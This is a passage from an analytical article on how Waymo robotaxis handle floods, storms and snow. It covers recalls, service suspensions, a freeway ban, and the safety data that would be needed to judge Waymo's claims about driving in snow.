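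Floods have tested Waymo's handling of dangerous weather more severely. In April 2026, floodwater swept an empty Waymo vehicle into a creek in San Antonio. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration confirmed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo said that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, and that it would restrict access to areas where flash floods could occur. Even after a software update, another Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

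On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked an intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded road before the company suspended its service at about 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The following Monday, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended the service at 4 a.m. Pausing before a storm avoids the missed exits and the stops in traffic, but also cancels some trips that would have been safe. It works less well for a sudden squall or a patch of ice on a clear morning.

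California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways that same week, after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. Waymo then stopped operating on freeways in every state. Regulators have restricted particular conditions after problems occurred in them, which is close to the reverse of licensing, where approval comes before operation. Neither the freeway order nor the flood recall concerns snow.

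To assess a claim like the one for the delivery vehicle, an outsider would need Waymo to publish, for each software version:

- the snow and ice conditions in which it permits driverless operation
- the miles and hard stops in those conditions, with and without a person in the driver's seat
- the failures and interventions there, and how it classified the interventions
- the number of missed exits from the ODD, and the number and outcome of safe stops

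Waymo had reported tens of thousands of miles in snow by 2025. If the total was 50,000 miles, all driverless and without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 30 times the rate Bloomfield and colleagues give for conventional vehicles.
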